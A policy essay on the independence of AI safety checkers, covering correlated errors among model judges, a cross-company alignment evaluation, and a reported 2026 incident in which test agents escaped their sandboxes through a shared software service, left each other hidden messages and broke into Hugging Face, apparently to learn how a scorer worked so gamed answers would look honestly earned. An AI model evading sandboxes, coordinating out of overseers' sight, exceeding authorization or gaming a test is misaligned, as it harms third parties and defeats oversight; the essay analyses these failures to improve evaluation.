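Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade 39 other models' answers to difficult questions. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models were. Using a competitor's model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral verdict. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

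Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points on the two question sets from public leaderboards. If that also holds for dangerous flaws, merging the companies would reduce the diversity of AI checkers less than opponents of a merger might expect, because models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

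A formula from survey statistics turns correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one short text followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would almost never all have been wrong. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Across three sets of such tasks, Kohli's corresponding figure for people was between four and six. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten models was worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random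 starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

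A majority vote may make poor use of what diversity the models have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. An overseer who investigates a single dissent can catch errors that a vote would miss, but 15 models would produce a lot of dissents to investigate.

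These studies use exam questions and short texts, and a shared "mistake" may sometimes be an error in the answer key. Someone searching a model for hidden dangers can also invent new approaches instead of choosing between fixed answers. The figures therefore don't carry over directly to safety testing, but they are still a good reason to keep people among the checkers and not to treat five approving AI reviewers as five separate opinions.

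### Testing a competitor's models

The developers may add more independence than their models do, because each developer has its own staff and testing methods. For example, in June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They found that no model from either company was extremely misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. But in simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two widely used OpenAI models, were often willing to help with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning attacks on sporting events or making bombs. In most cases a simple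 request was enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Bowman and colleagues argue that no single research team can try every useful way to test for such behavior, and that unpublished testing inside companies leaves blind spots. They say Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's half of the exercise. This is the best available evidence that a competitor's tests add to what a developer learns from its own, though an outsider's finding doesn't prove that the developer had missed the problem.

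The exercise was much weaker than a safety inspection. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not have delayed their release. Anthropic's testers used OpenAI's models through its developer API and did not run tests that require a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters for them, so the results don't show what ordinary ChatGPT users would have seen. Claude models also ran many of the simulated conversations and graded them. The grading was usually blind to which model was being tested, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that Claude could still have favored models that resembled it.

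A single project could have two internal teams run different tests on the same model, but it could not easily reproduce a competitor that has built its own frontier model and would gain from finding a flaw in someone else's.

### What outsiders found after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with a set of problems called ExploitGym. The test environment was supposed to isolate the software agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

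According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know about this message board or understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests, but the agents built a new board by July 8. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

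Hugging Face found the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned of its role on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its own network.

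OpenAI then invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. Many observers had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive the investigators found.

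The outside investigators first worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them another 1,196 records, covering most of the agents on the board. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, so it isn't always clear who discovered what. OpenAI's account describes the missed warnings in May and the absent monitors, and the investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded.

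The investigation was less independent than the word suggests:

- OpenAI decided which dates it covered, and could remove any information that was not already public.
- The investigators spent six days at the company. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.
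- METR admits that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace such behavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. These investigations could take weeks or months and would need deep access. A law could guarantee that access, so investigators would not depend on being invited.

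The attack also resembled the unilateralist's curse. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and declined to join, but none of them had a veto, so the willing agents went ahead. One agent hesitated over running unauthorized code, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

### Safeguards that fail together

Adding safeguards can make a system less safe, as Scott Sagan argued after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. His 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways this can happen. One cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. People may do less because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. The people in charge may also take bigger risks because they feel protected,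 which he calls overcompensation. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force as it added guards and found support for two of these three effects.

OpenAI's test environment had a common-mode error. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all the sandboxes fetched software through the same internal service. The agents used that service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, so thousands of sandboxes gave much less protection than you would expect from their number. OpenAI's confidence in the sandboxes may also have made monitoring these tests seem less urgent, which would be a case of overcompensation, but its account doesn't establish this.

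Adding checkers can bring no benefit if each relies on the others to catch flaws. Four checkers who each miss 80% of flaws for this reason would together miss about 41% (0.8⁴), slightly more than one careful checker who misses 40%. In a national project, the developer's own safety team, an outside evaluator and a government office might each sign off on a model partly because the other two had. Making each write its conclusion before seeing the others' would reduce this danger.

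Adding evaluators also increases the security risk, because each one with access to the weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Sagan accepted that extra guards could still improve security overall, but he wanted planners to consider how the new guards might fail before hiring them. For AI, this means preferring one checker with different methods and a different employer over several more like the existing ones.

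### Rival teams inside one project

A single project could set up its own competing safety teams. They could have the weights, the training records and the security clearances, so secrecy would hinder them less than it would hinder outsiders. This can work, because the two American weapons laboratories had the same owner and still became useful reviewers of each other's designs.

But separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have with unrelated faults, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Safety teams that trained at the same few companies would probably share mistakes at least as often. A project could reduce this overlap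 by hiring from different fields and forbidding the teams to share tests until each has reported.

Whoever picks a rival team can influence what it finds. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, write a separate assessment of the Soviet Union. The organizers chose people who already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat, and several of the team's claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. A director who wanted to speed up the AI project could likewise appoint a second safety team that was sure to disagree with the first.

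Secrecy rules inside the project could still keep a safety team from seeing the military work in which a model behaved badly. OpenAI's leaders missed a warning from another internal team even without such barriers. Rival teams would therefore need the right to see each other's incident reports and a way to send their own to someone outside the director's chain of command.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

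Outside evaluators are more independent because they have different employers, but they need access. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised to admit would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. One of them could notice a warning like the one in May and report it to people who don't answer to the team that missed it. But after enough months in the same office, an evaluator may start to share the developer's assumptions. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but a country with only one project would have nowhere else to send them.

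A merger would also weaken evaluators' bargaining position. METR worried about its relations with developers even though it could work with several of them. METR could still investigate Anthropic's models if OpenAI stopped inviting it, but an evaluator that offended the country's only frontier project would have no other frontier models to examine.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a law that OpenAI proposed in June. Developers would have to hire independent auditors every year and let CAISI, the government's center for evaluating AI, test their most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Khan objects that the deadline rule would protect the public least when CAISI had the most work. She also points out that few auditors are qualified yet, and that developers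 would choose and pay them. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks assessments by the government itself might be faster and more independent.

This advice makes sense for private developers but much less for a national project. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is independent of OpenAI but would answer to the same president as the project's director. Private auditors or a body with its own legal protection would be more independent of the project, even if it paid them. Regulating several companies could also lead to shared mistakes. If they all had to pass the same official test, a flaw it missed could get through at every company. Khan warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it was testing, which would make the test more likely to miss such a flaw. CAISI could require a common minimum set of tests and still let each evaluator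 add its own.

Classification would restrict outside evaluators more than internal teams. They would need clearances, which the government could withdraw, and they could publish little. The project could still learn from a secret report, but other experts could not correct the report's mistakes. METR's report describes its methods and weaknesses in enough detail for readers to judge how much to trust it. If the agents had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have announced the break-in, but the public might never have learned who did it or why.

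### Allied institutes

An allied government's institute would be the hardest checker for a president to control, because he could not fire its staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models and worked with its American counterpart. A treaty could require the British institute's approval before the project trained or deployed a model above a certain capability level. The institute would have to keep some of its tests to itself, because developers could train a model to pass tests they had seen, and tests that the British and American institutes designed together would share weaknesses.

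Britain would not be completely independent. It relies on the United States for intelligence and military technology, so its government might hesitate to publish a damaging result. It might also want the project to succeed quickly, especially if it expected a share of the benefits. An institute from a country with different interests would be more independent, but American security officers would be less willing to give it access.

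The United States has cut off an ally's access before. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain built its own bomb, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. The worry about secrets was reasonable, since Klaus Fuchs, who had come with the British team, was a spy, although American officials did not yet know it. An allied evaluator today would face the same suspicion, which would be harder to allay if the evaluator needed its own copy of the model's weights. It could do many tests by questioning the model inside an American facility.
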